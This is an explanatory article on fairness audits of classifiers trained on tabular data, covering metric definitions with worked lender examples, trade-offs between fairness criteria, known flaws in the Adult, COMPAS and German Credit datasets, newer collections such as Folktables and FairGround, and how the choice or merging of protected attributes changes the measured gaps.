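# Fairness audits of classifiers across real-world tabular datasets: where bias arises

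## What a fairness audit of a classifier measures

A fairness audit compares a classifier's decisions across groups of people. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, for example loan applicants into those who will repay and those who will not. The researcher runs it on records of people with known outcomes, counts the right and wrong decisions for each group, such as men and women or younger and older people, and reports how far the groups differ. Classifiers of this kind inform decisions on mortgages, hiring and prison sentences.

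Tabular classification uses a table in which each row describes one person and each column holds one fact, such as age, occupation or savings. One column, the label, holds the outcome to predict. A learning algorithm uses some of the rows to produce a rule for predicting the label from the other columns. The researcher then applies the rule to the remaining rows and compares each prediction with the true label.

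Before measuring anything, the auditor has to choose a favourable label, a protected attribute and a privileged group. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), which introduced IBM's open-source auditing toolkit of the same name, defines these terms. The favourable label is the outcome that gives a person an advantage, such as receiving a loan. The protected attribute is the column that divides people into groups, such as sex, race or age. The privileged group is the one with a historical, systematic advantage, and the auditor compares the unprivileged group with it. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the favourable label in the data. Which group is privileged is the auditor's assumption, and it can change from one table to the next. Bellamy and colleagues treat men as privileged in data on income and credit, and women as privileged in data on reoffending.

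*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes three datasets that appear often in this research. Adult holds 48,842 US census records from 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS, named after a commercial risk score used in US courts, covers 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict a new arrest within two years. German Credit labels 1,000 bank customers from 1973 to 1975 as good or bad credit risks.

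### Counting decisions in two groups

Suppose a lender has records on 100 past borrowers in group A (privileged) and 100 in group B (unprivileged). The favourable label is repayment. In group A 50 people repaid, and in group B 20 did. The lender's classifier predicts repayment for 50 people in group A, of whom 40 repaid, and for 20 people in group B, of whom 14 repaid.

Every borrower then falls into one of four cells. A true positive has the favourable label and gets the favourable prediction. A false positive gets the favourable prediction without having the label. A false negative has the label but gets the unfavourable prediction, and a true negative has neither the favourable label nor the favourable prediction. The number of borrowers in each cell makes up the confusion matrix, and a group audit needs one matrix per group.

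| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | 40 | 14 |
| False negatives (FN) | 10 | 6 |
| False positives (FP) | 10 | 6 |
| True negatives (TN) | 40 | 74 |
| People (n) | 100 | 100 |
| Base rate, (TP + FN) / n | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Rate of favourable predictions, (TP + FP) / n | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| True positive rate, TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate, FP / (FP + TN) | 0.20 | 0.075 |
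| Precision, TP / (TP + FP) | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Overall accuracy would be a poor guide here. The classifier classifies 80 people correctly in group A and 88 in group B, but a person who would repay is less likely to get a loan in group B than in group A.

### The four differences

The statistical parity difference, which many papers call the demographic parity difference, compares how often each group gets the favourable prediction, right or wrong:

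[TP(B) + FP(B)] / n(B) − [TP(A) + FP(A)] / n(A) = 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30

The difference in favourable prediction rates runs from −1 to 1. Zero means equal rates, and a negative value means that the unprivileged group gets the favourable prediction less often. The same subtraction on the labels gives the difference in base rates. In the Adult dataset, for example, Bellamy and colleagues compute −0.1974 for women relative to men before training any classifier. For the lender, the difference in the labels is also −0.30, because each group happens to have as many false positives as false negatives.

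Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that statistical parity rules out even a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. A lender who made no mistakes at all would approve 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, and would still score −0.30. Their alternative, equal opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. The equal opportunity difference is therefore the gap in true positive rates:

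TP(B) / [TP(B) + FN(B)] − TP(A) / [TP(A) + FN(A)] = 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10

This too runs from −1 to 1, with a negative value to the disadvantage of the unprivileged group.

Equalized odds is stricter because it also requires equal false positive rates, so that people who would not repay have the same chance of a mistaken approval in each group. The lender's gap in false positive rates is 0.075 − 0.20 = −0.125. The two gaps are usually combined into a single number by taking the larger one, ignoring sign, as the open-source toolkit Fairlearn does in its guide *Common fairness metrics*. The lender's equalized odds difference is then 0.125, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because it has no sign, this number doesn't show which group is worse off.

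Predictive parity starts from the prediction and looks at how often it turns out correct. Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025), in *Uncovering Fairness through Data Complexity as an Early Indicator*, use the false discovery rate, the share of favourable predictions that are wrong:

FP(B) / [TP(B) + FP(B)] − FP(A) / [TP(A) + FP(A)] = 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10

A study that used precision would report the same fact as 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10. Either way, the difference can range from −1 to 1. Its sign is harder to interpret than the signs of the other differences, because more mistakes among group B's approvals could mean that the lender was more lenient with group B, or that the table's columns predict repayment less well for its members.

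Papers can use the same name for metrics they compute differently, so a reader has to check the formulas before comparing figures across papers. Le Quy and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the lender's statistical parity figure would be +0.30 in their survey. They measure equalized odds by adding the two gaps, which gives 0.225 on a scale that ends at 2. Bellamy and colleagues average the two gaps and keep the sign, which gives −0.1125. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), a recent study of hiring software, computes the equal opportunity difference as above, disadvantaged group minus privileged group.

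### How small is small enough

Differences of exactly zero are rare, so auditors need a tolerance. A common convention counts any difference between −0.1 and 0.1 as fair. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues adopt this convention and use the metric implementations in IBM's toolkit. The documentation of Holistic AI, another software library, lists the same interval as the reference range for several difference metrics. The lender fails this standard on statistical parity and, narrowly, on equalized odds. Its equal opportunity difference of −0.10 is exactly at the limit. One more correct approval in group B would move it to −0.05, since only 20 people in that group repaid.

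The ±0.1 interval is little more than a convention. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that these metrics are real-valued, with no built-in threshold for unfairness, and questions the grounds for calling a 10% difference in acceptance rates fair enough. The result also depends on whether an audit uses the difference between rates or their ratio. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US employment regulation, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Approval rates of 2% and 10% differ by 0.08, which passes the ±0.1 test, but their ratio is 0.2, which fails the four-fifths rule. For rates of 78% and 95%, the results are reversed.

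People also reuse one tool's thresholds in another without much justification. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reports that Aequitas, another auditing toolkit, applied limits of 0.8 and 1.25 to ratios that the employment rule never covered, such as the ratio of false positive rates. It also describes a data scientist who found no suggested threshold in Fairlearn, looked in IBM's toolkit, and took the 80% figure from there.

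### Why the criteria conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk COMPAS score. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how with an equation that holds within any group:

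false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

Here p is the proportion of the group that belongs to the positive class. In Chouldechova's paper the positive class is reoffending, but the algebra is the same if it is the favourable label. For the lender's group A the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.43 × 0.70 = 0.075, as in the table. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but a different p, their false positive rates have to differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance in the errors was unavoidable once the score satisfied predictive parity.

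The lender could try to repair its classifier by changing only the decisions for group B. With 16 true positives and 4 false positives in that group, the true positive rate and precision both rise to 0.80, matching group A. But the false positive rate falls to 0.05, compared with 0.20 in group A, and the statistical parity difference is still −0.30. Equalized odds would require 16 true positives and 16 false positives, but precision in group B would then drop to 0.50, and the statistical parity difference would be −0.18. Statistical parity would require 50 approvals in group B, where only 20 people repaid, so at least 30 approvals would be mistakes.

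*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. It considered two conditions: a given score should correspond to the same probability of the outcome in each group, and people with the same true outcome should have the same average score in each group. Both conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, and both can nearly hold only if one of those two cases nearly holds. The choice of metric is therefore partly a judgement about which errors do more harm, and improving the algorithm does not remove the need for that judgement.

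### How bias enters the data

Equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity are all computed as if the label were correct. If the label is faulty, a classifier can score well on any of them while reproducing the fault. *Bias on Demand* (Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) presents a generator of artificial data that simulates several ways in which faulty labels and other problems arise. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues take four kinds of bias from that paper.

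Historical bias is present when data accurately record an unequal world. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of crime, where even a perfect measure would reflect the history that led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods.

Measurement bias arises when a column is a flawed proxy for what it is meant to measure. Arrests often serve as a proxy for crimes, but arrest rates are higher where there are more police patrols, and an arrest does not imply guilt (Mahoney, Varshney and Hind, *AI Fairness*, 2020).

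Representation bias occurs when a dataset has too few cases from some part of the population. Data from smartphone apps, for instance, under-represent older and poorer people, who are less likely to own smartphones. Suresh and Guttag add that careful sampling does not always prevent this. A group that makes up 5% of the population will make up 5% of a representative sample, and the model may still be less reliable for its members.

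Omitted variable bias arises when a relevant variable is missing from the data. If the lender's table had no income column, the algorithm would rely more on columns correlated with income, such as postcode, and would overestimate the risk of lending to people with good incomes in poor districts. Researchers can create this bias in artificial data by deleting a relevant column before training, as *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) describes.

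### From a gap to a cause

A gap between groups does not by itself establish discrimination. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted men to its graduate programmes at a higher rate than women. Yet when researchers looked at individual departments, only four of 85 showed bias against women. Women had applied more often to departments with more competitive requirements. Fairlearn uses the case to warn against relying on aggregate figures. It also notes that a violation of the four-fifths rule is not enough to prove illegal discrimination, because someone must still show a causal link. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The absence of a gap does not establish fairness either. A lender who chose carefully in group A and at random in group B could approve equal shares of both and have a statistical parity difference of zero.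 The reliability of the metrics as measurements is also in doubt.

If the gap is real and unwanted, the next step is to find its source. This is hard to do from an audit of a single dataset, because similar gaps can have different causes. Suresh and Guttag tell a story about two engineers whose models both disadvantage women. The first has a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces, and the problem shrinks when she collects more pictures of women. The second has a model that rates women as less suitable job candidates, but collecting more records of women changes nothing. The labels in the second case were human ratings of the candidates, so more records meant more of the same ratings.

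Hardt and colleagues proved a general version of this. Any test that uses only the group, the true label and the prediction will give identical results for some situations with different causes, including some that people would judge differently. All the differences defined above are tests of this type. The lender's gap of −0.30 could come from group B's lower recorded repayment, from an algorithm that amplifies small differences, or from the set-up, meaning the auditor's choice of groups, favourable label and cut-off score. An auditor with only one table, one algorithm and one set-up cannot tell how much of the gap comes from each, because nothing varies. Training a second algorithm on the same table would help, but only for that table.

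Two or three tables are not much better than one, because Adult, COMPAS and German Credit differ in almost everything, including size, decade, country, type of outcome and which group counts as privileged. When Bellamy and colleagues applied methods for reducing bias to the three, the improvement in the data was smallest for German Credit, "possibly because it is the smallest in size". That is a reasonable guess, but three tables are too few to separate the effect of size from those of the other differences. That takes many more tables, and public collections now offer dozens.

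## The collections of datasets and what is in them

For years, researchers mostly tested fairness methods on tables that earlier papers had used. For *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Fabris, Messina and colleagues searched seven major conferences and more than twenty workshops from 2014 to mid-2021. They found 558 articles on fairness and documented 226 datasets, including collections of images and text. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. Only six other datasets appeared in ten or more articles, and over 100 appeared in just one.

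Reusing the same few tables makes it easy to compare a new method with an old one, but an error in one table can then affect dozens of papers.

### Faults in the popular tables

German Credit has the most obvious error. It records sex only in a column that combines it with marital status. In 2019 Ulrike Grömping, of Beuth University of Applied Sciences in Berlin, published a correction that drew on German-language sources. The UCI Machine Learning Repository hosts the corrected table as *South German Credit* (2019). According to its notes, single men share a code with women who are not single, so nobody can recover a customer's sex from the column.

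A difference between men and women on German Credit therefore has no clear meaning. Fabris and colleagues cite eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that nevertheless used sex as the protected attribute there, and Suárez Ferreira and colleagues also used it in 2025. The base rate is also artificial because the sample heavily over-represents bad credits, which make up 300 of its 1,000 rows.

COMPAS has a processing error as well as deeper problems. ProPublica compiled the table to study who reoffended within two years. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had applied a two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to people who did. It therefore kept some people who entered the data late and reoffended quickly, but dropped others from the same months who did not reoffend. This makes the table's reoffending rates too high, presumably including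 the 51% and 39% that Chouldechova reported for black and white defendants.

In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) raise objections that correcting the cut-off would not resolve. They examined data from risk assessment instruments, the scoring tools that US courts use before trial. The label in such data is a new arrest, which is an unreliable sign of a new crime. Officials often record a defendant's race by observation instead of asking, and the criminal history columns can carry racial bias from earlier arrests and convictions. Bao and colleagues conclude that results on such data support only limited claims about real-world outcomes.

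### Gathering old tables and making new ones

Le Quy and colleagues included a dataset in their 2021 survey if it was public and at least three fairness papers had used it. The resulting 15 datasets range in size from 118 candidates for promotion, in the Ricci dataset, to 299,285 census records. Six are about finance, four about education, three about crime, one about hospital patients and one about job promotion. None has records from after 2014. The three-paper rule ensured that other researchers had found the datasets usable, but it also favoured those already popular.

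Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) made new tables in *Retiring Adult*. They started with the Adult dataset, whose documentation gives its source only as the "1994 Census database". By matching its columns one at a time against census records, they traced it to a supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 US households. They then used the exact incomes in the original records to show how much fairness results on Adult depend on its $50,000 income threshold.

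Ding and colleagues built the new tables from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million US households a year. Federal law requires people to answer it, so response rates are high. The researchers defined five prediction tasks and released them with a software package, Folktables. The figures below are for the whole country in 2018. Boosted trees are a standard algorithm that combines many small decision trees.

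| Task | Outcome to predict | People included | Rows | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner label | Accuracy of boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Earns over $50,000 | Over 16, working, income of at least $100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public coverage | Has public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Mobility | Had the same address a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
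| Employment | Has a job | Aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Travel time | Commutes for over 20 minutes | Over 16, employed | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Researchers can load each task for any of the 50 states or Puerto Rico and for any year from 2014 to 2018, which gives 51 × 5 = 255 tables per task. All the tables for a task have the same columns and outcome, so an auditor can measure how much a fairness gap varies between states without also changing the outcome, for example from income to arrests.

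The tasks still all come from one survey of one country, and some are less informative than others. Ding and colleagues restricted the mobility task to young adults to make its labels more balanced. Even so, boosted trees beat always guessing the more common label by only 2.1 percentage points, so an audit of that task examines a classifier that has learned very little.

### Telling a program what is fair

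To repeat an audit over many tables, a program needs each table's favourable label, protected attribute and privileged group in a form it can read. Survey papers gave this information in prose, and OpenML, a large online repository, had thousands of ready-to-use tables without it. *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification* (Hirzel and Feffer, 2023) provides 20 short functions, each of which fetches one table and returns this information in machine-readable form. Fifteen of the tables download automatically from OpenML, and users have to download the other five by hand.

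For German Credit, the favourable label is "good". If the protected attribute is age, the privileged group is people aged 26 or over. If it is sex, the metadata list three categories of men as privileged, including single men. This follows the faulty documentation, which gives single men their own category, so anyone who relies on the metadata repeats the error. Hirzel and Feffer say users should consult stakeholders when making such choices, and they chose a simple format that is easy to change. They also hope future papers will test fairness methods on at least 20 datasets.

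*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) introduced FairGround, the largest of these collections, in October 2025. FairGround began with 37 tables from the survey by Fabris and colleagues and added the Folktables tasks. It records where each table came from and how to load it. One name can refer to several tables. Bank Marketing, for example, is four files with different numbers of rows and columns. FairGround lists such versions separately and has 44 entries, which range from 118 to over 3.2 million rows and from 4 to 1,941 columns.

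Simson and colleagues combine these entries with different protected attributes to get 136 scenarios. If an entry has fewer than four protected attributes, they use each one alone and also in pairs. So a table with sex and age gives three scenarios: sex alone, age alone, and the two combined. For entries with four or more, they use only single attributes to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

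They also excluded some tables, but their paper is inconsistent about how many. In the main text, they mention 11, excluded for reasons such as doubtful provenance or restricted access. In the appendix, they count 11 without open access and another 18 with other problems. Those 18 include cancer statistics for whole states instead of individuals, drug-dosage files with no protected attributes, versions of COMPAS whose processing was unclear, and a table of diabetes tests on Native American women for which the relevant protected attribute was unclear. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues kept the diabetes table in their own collection of 30 cases and treated women under 40 as the privileged group.

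### Fewer sources than entries

The collections contain fewer independent sources than datasets, because some datasets are different versions, years or subsets of the same survey or file. In the table below, each survey or file counts as one source.

| Collection | Entries | Separate sources | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Quy and colleagues | 15 | 12 | 118 to 299,285 |
| Ding and colleagues, nationwide tables for 2018 | 5 | 1 | 620,937 to 3,236,107 |
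| Hirzel and Feffer | 20 | 16 | 118 to 48,842 |
| Suárez Ferreira and colleagues | 30 | 24 | 70 to 60,420 |
| Simson and colleagues | 44 | 22 | 118 to 3,236,107 |

Suárez Ferreira and colleagues build 30 cases from 24 sources by using some tables more than once with different protected attributes. Three cases come from records of 855 young people in the juvenile justice system of Catalonia. COMPAS, a table of diabetes patients, a health and retirement survey and a table of law students provide two each. Reusing a table helps to isolate the effect of the protected attribute, because everything else stays the same. But the repeated cases share their rows and labels, so a pattern that holds in all three Catalan cases is weaker evidence than one that holds in three unrelated tables. Two of the 24 sources, "credit" and "default", may also be versions of one Taiwanese dataset, since they have similar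 row counts (29,623 and 30,000) and the same protected attribute.

FairGround has more entries than this but fewer sources. Three of its 44 entries are synthetic datasets, and the other 41 come from 19 sources of real data. Ten of these are Folktables tables, one large and one small for each task. Bank Marketing and German Credit supply four each, and German Credit appears in both its faulty and its corrected form.

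The collections also overlap. All except Folktables include Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Ricci, Student Performance, the law school data, the Taiwanese credit card data, and Communities and Crime. Two studies based on different collections may therefore agree partly because they used the same tables.

Some entries have little to do with discrimination between people. One of the 30 cases is a table of 6,492 wines, with colour as the "protected" attribute and white as the privileged value. It can show whether a statistical pattern holds when any two groups differ, but not how a classifier treats people. Another case, a table of nursery-school applications, uses the family's finances as the protected attribute, which is at least a plausible concern for an admissions policy. FairGround uses the same column. In Communities and Crime, each row is a place. Hirzel and Feffer divide the places by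 whether more than 6% of residents are black, so the resulting gap measures how a classifier treats communities rather than individuals.

Size varies too. Eleven of the 30 cases have 1,000 rows or fewer, and one covers just 70 older adults.

### Whose records they are

According to Simson and colleagues, nearly 60% of the FairGround datasets come from the United States. Their country table adds up to 47 instead of 44, but the figure is roughly right. American datasets make up 25 of the 44 listed entries, or 57%. Counting each source once and leaving out the synthetic datasets gives 10 of 19, or 53%. The other countries look better represented than they are. Portugal's six entries come from two sources, and Germany's four are all versions of German Credit.

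Economics and law each account for 23.4% of FairGround, finance for 12.7% and education for 10.7%. The economics share comes almost entirely from Folktables. The tables on policing and courts are all American, covering defendants in Florida, crime rates in US communities, police stops in New York and a Chicago police list. Researchers can therefore use FairGround to study how results vary within American criminal justice, but not whether they would be similar under another legal system. The Catalan data are a rare example in the collections of criminal justice data from outside the US.

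In *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024) looked for a European replacement for the three popular tables. Using a search engine that covers more than 200 fairness datasets, they found 22 tables suitable for classification with a good or bad outcome. Fourteen were from the United States, three from Europe, one from Asia and none from Africa or Oceania. When they also required open access and data no more than 25 years old, only one European table remained, Student Performance, which comes from two Portuguese schools.

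Even that table was a disappointing benchmark. A classifier that Legast and colleagues trained on it without bias mitigation showed almost no difference between girls and boys in statistical parity or equal opportunity. They found a gap by age, but older pupils have often failed a year, and past failure is a reasonable predictor of exam results.

### Loading a table the same way each time

Versions of the same dataset can differ in size and in the label to be predicted. The law school dataset has 20,798 rows in the survey by Le Quy and colleagues, 20,800 in Hirzel and Feffer's suite, 20,715 in the 30-case study, and 22,407 or 18,692 in FairGround's two versions. Le Quy and colleagues predict whether a student passes the bar exam, while Hirzel and Feffer predict whether the student's undergraduate grades are above a certain level.

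The FairGround software makes these choices explicit. It downloads a table from its original source, because many licences forbid redistributing the data, then prepares it, transforms it and splits its rows into training and test sets. The user can save the result after each step. During the transformation, the user chooses whether to drop columns with missing values, drop rows with missing values, or fill the gaps. By default, the software fills gaps in a numerical column with the column's median and gaps in a text column with a placeholder. It can also turn text categories into yes-or-no columns and combine several protected attributes into one.

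Many bias mitigation methods accept only two groups and two labels. For these methods, FairGround uses the favourable label that its annotators recorded, and if there is none it can contrast the most common label with all the others. It divides people into a majority and a minority group, which is convenient for a large experiment but differs from dividing them into privileged and unprivileged groups. If women outnumber men in a dataset, they become the majority group, whether or not they have had an advantage. Simson and colleagues describe their defaults as transparent starting points that users can change, not as correct answers.

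Each entry also has 35 facts that the annotators recorded, such as country and licence, and 27 that the software computes. The computed facts include the size of each group, its base rate, and how well a model can predict the protected attribute from the other columns. Researchers can use them to look for tables with a particular property, such as a large difference in base rates.

### Choosing a small but varied subset

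Running every method on all 136 scenarios takes a lot of computing time, so Simson and colleagues wrote an algorithm that picks smaller subsets based on how differently bias mitigation methods perform on the scenarios. They ran seven methods on every scenario and recorded how much each changed two measures of accuracy and two of fairness, compared with logistic regression, a simple standard classifier.

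They then compared the scenarios in pairs using Spearman correlation, which depends only on the ranking of the results. A value of 1 means that two scenarios rank the results in the same order, and −1 means that the order is reversed. The algorithm starts with the scenario that has the lowest average correlation with all the others. For each remaining candidate j it then computes the average correlation with the scenarios already in the subset C:

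average correlation of j = (sum of the correlations between j and each scenario in C) / (number of scenarios in C)

The algorithm adds the candidate whose correlations with the subset's members have the lowest average, removes other scenarios based on the same dataset from the pool, and repeats. For example, if the subset has two members, a candidate with correlations of 0.5 and −0.3 averages 0.10, and one with 0.1 and −0.3 averages −0.10, so the algorithm adds the second. It stops when the subset reaches a chosen size or when no candidate's average is below a chosen limit.

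With a fixed size of five, the algorithm chose public health insurance by race, heart disease by sex, mortgage applications by sex and race, New York police stops by sex, race and age, and employment by race. With a limit of zero, it chose 22 scenarios. Other subsets include only tables with permissive licences, or at most one table per country. The largest one-per-country subset has ten tables, but only seven each come from a single identified country. Of the other three, one is synthetic, one covers three countries and one draws on people from around the world.

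Some evidence suggests that a varied subset is more informative than the popular tables Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Three of the seven methods never came first on either fairness measure on those three tables, but every method came first at least once on the five-table subset with permissive licences. A researcher who used only those three might have dismissed methods that work well elsewhere.

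However, the selection does not guarantee variety in the data. The algorithm treats different versions of a table as different datasets, so its 22 scenarios come from only 12 sources. Folktables supplies six of the scenarios, and COMPAS and German Credit supply three each. The subset includes both the large and the small version of the public insurance table, each with race as the protected attribute. This is possible because the algorithm uses an average, so a candidate can closely resemble one member if it differs enough from the rest. The rankings may also depend on very small differences, since many of the methods changed the scores by 0.01 or less.

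### What papers still use

The new collections have not replaced the old tables. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 software engineering studies, with a search up to September 2025. Adult appeared in 48 of them, German Credit in 37, COMPAS in 30 and Bank Marketing in 27. Folktables is not among the nine datasets listed as the most common. The review goes back to about 2017, so the counts partly reflect papers published before the larger collections existed. The counts are also not directly comparable with those of Fabris and colleagues, who searched mainly machine learning conferences and included papers on images and text.

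Researchers still use old tables partly because they need to compare new methods with earlier ones. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), which improves on an earlier fairness method, reports results on COMPAS because the earlier method was tested on it. The paper acknowledges Bao and colleagues' criticisms of COMPAS and cautions that the table has no reliable ground truth.

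## How the choice of protected attribute changes the result

Most tabular datasets about people have several columns that could serve as the protected attribute. Switching columns changes the measured gap, even if the classifier makes the same decisions. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), a comparison of bias mitigation methods, therefore treats sex and race as separate tasks in Adult and COMPAS, and sex and age as separate tasks in a credit dataset.

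### Sex, race and age in the same table

The same classifier can show a much larger gap for one protected attribute than for another. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used a 2022 US telephone survey of 442,067 people to build models that predict whether someone has ever had a heart attack. They chose a cut-off score meant to find at least 85% of the people who had, and compared true positive rates between groups at that cut-off. The gap was 0.128 by sex, 0.243 by race and ethnicity, and 0.597 by age band, so an audit that checked only sex would have missed the largest gap.

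The three figures are not fully comparable. Sex has two groups here and the other attributes have more, and having more groups tends to widen the gap between the best and worst group. Heart attacks are also rare among young adults, so a model that uses age gives young adults low scores and probably misses most of the few who have had one.

The gap between sexes can be larger than the gap between racial groups. Le Quy and colleagues report base rates for several attributes in German Credit and in KDD Census-Income, a dataset of US survey records from 1994 and 1995. In the census data, 10.0% of men and 2.5% of women earn over $50,000, compared with 6.7% of white and 3.2% of non-white people. The table below lists these differences beside the heart attack results, although the differences from Le Quy and colleagues are in the labels, not in predictions.

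| Data | Quantity compared | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack survey | True positive rate, ignoring sign | 0.128 | 0.243 | 0.597 |
| KDD Census-Income | Base rate, unprivileged minus privileged | −0.075 | −0.035 | not reported |
| German Credit | Base rate, unprivileged minus privileged | −0.075 (faulty column) | no column | −0.149 |

Fixing a gap for one attribute does not necessarily fix it for another. Le Quy and colleagues fitted a network of statistical dependencies to each table. In Adult, they found a direct link between sex and race and suggested that making a classifier fair by sex might also make it fair by race. They found no such link in the census table and advised researchers to work on both attributes.

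### Merging groups

The Adult dataset has five race categories. Le Quy and colleagues follow common practice and merge them into white (86%) and non-white (14%). *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* does the same for Adult, but for COMPAS it keeps only the two largest racial groups, which leaves all other defendants out of the audit.

Merging can hide a gap completely. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of three groups and approves 50 in group A, 30 in group B and 70 in group C. An auditor who merges B and C compares A with a combined rate of

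[n(B) × rate(B) + n(C) × rate(C)] / [n(B) + n(C)] = (30 + 70) / 200 = 0.50

The statistical parity difference is then zero, although the lender approves members of group C more than twice as often as members of group B.

When an audit merges groups, the result also depends on how many people each group contributes. Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants in group A, 30% in group B and 70% in group C, and the audit compares A with B and C combined. If B and C have equal numbers of applicants, their combined approval rate is 50%, the same as A's. With 100 applicants in B and 300 in C, the combined rate is 60%, which is 10 percentage points above A's. With 300 in B and 100 in C, it is 40%, which is 10 points below. The lender's approval rate for each group is the same in all three cases. A white/non-white gap can therefore differ between two states or two decades simply because the non-white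 population has a different make-up.

The alternative is to keep the groups separate and subtract the lowest rate from the highest, which gives 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 for this lender. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) measures demographic parity this way on US census data. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) also uses this measure and excludes groups with fewer than 100 test records because rates in very small groups are unreliable.

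Keeping every category also causes problems, because some categories do not describe a group of people. Zhang and Chu tested a small language model as a classifier on 69,370 Californian mortgage applications. The sex column has a "Joint" category for two applicants of different sexes, which covers 43% of the applications. With this category included, the equalized odds difference by sex exceeded the study's tolerance of 0.05 because of a gap between the false positive rates of joint applications and women's applications. Between men and women alone, the difference was 0.028, which is within the tolerance. Joint applications may well deserve their own check, but a failure there is not evidence that the model treats women worse than men.

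### Where "young" ends

Auditors who want to compare two age groups have to pick a cut-off, which for German Credit is usually 25. *FairContrast* (2025) uses 25 because earlier work found that this split had the highest potential for discriminatory impact. This is a sensible way to look for harm, but it selects the age split for its large gap, and nobody searched through definitions of sex in the same way. Comparing the two gaps therefore makes age look worse than it would with a cut-off chosen in advance.

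In the Adult dataset, Le Quy and colleagues compare people aged 25 to 60 with everyone younger or older. This grouping suits the income label because few people under 25 or over 60 earn more than $50,000, but it cannot distinguish a disadvantage for the young from one for the old. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* divides the same column at 40 because age discrimination law protects workers over that age. A 50-year-old is therefore in the privileged group in the first study and the unprivileged group in the second.

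### Combining attributes

Checking sex and race one at a time can miss a gap that appears only when they are combined. Suppose a lender makes these approvals:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Black applicants | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Approval rates are equal for men and women and for white and black applicants, so the statistical parity difference is zero for both sex and race. But the rates for the four groups defined by sex and race together differ by up to 0.20.

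Splitting groups into subgroups can never shrink the gap between the highest and lowest approval rates, as long as the auditor keeps all the subgroups. A group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so at least one subgroup has a rate as high as the group's or higher, and at least one has a rate as low or lower. Audits with more groups therefore tend to report larger gaps for the same decisions. In the Adult dataset, combining five race categories with two sexes produces ten groups, some of them small.

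Simson and colleagues lose much of this detail when they reduce several attributes to two groups for methods that accept only two. In the example above, an auditor might compare white men with everyone else. The difference in approval rates would be 140/300 − 60/100 = −0.13, and the second group would include black women, whom the lender approves as often as white men.

Even with separate groups, a single summary number can hide a change in which group is worst off. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* notes that two audits can report the same accuracy for the worst-off group even when that group differs between them.

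### Who counts as privileged

Of the 30 cases collected by Suárez Ferreira and colleagues, 19 use sex or gender as the protected attribute. Women are the privileged group in nine of these, including COMPAS, the Catalan juvenile justice records, heart disease, arrhythmia, and the health and retirement survey. Men are privileged in the diabetes and Parkinson's datasets, so the privileged group differs even among the health datasets.

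A group can be called "privileged" because it has a historical advantage or because it has the favourable label more often. For income in Adult, men are privileged in both senses. In COMPAS, women are privileged mainly in the second sense, because they reoffend less often, and it is hard to see them as the group with a historical advantage. An auditor working through dozens of tables will meet cases where the two meanings conflict.

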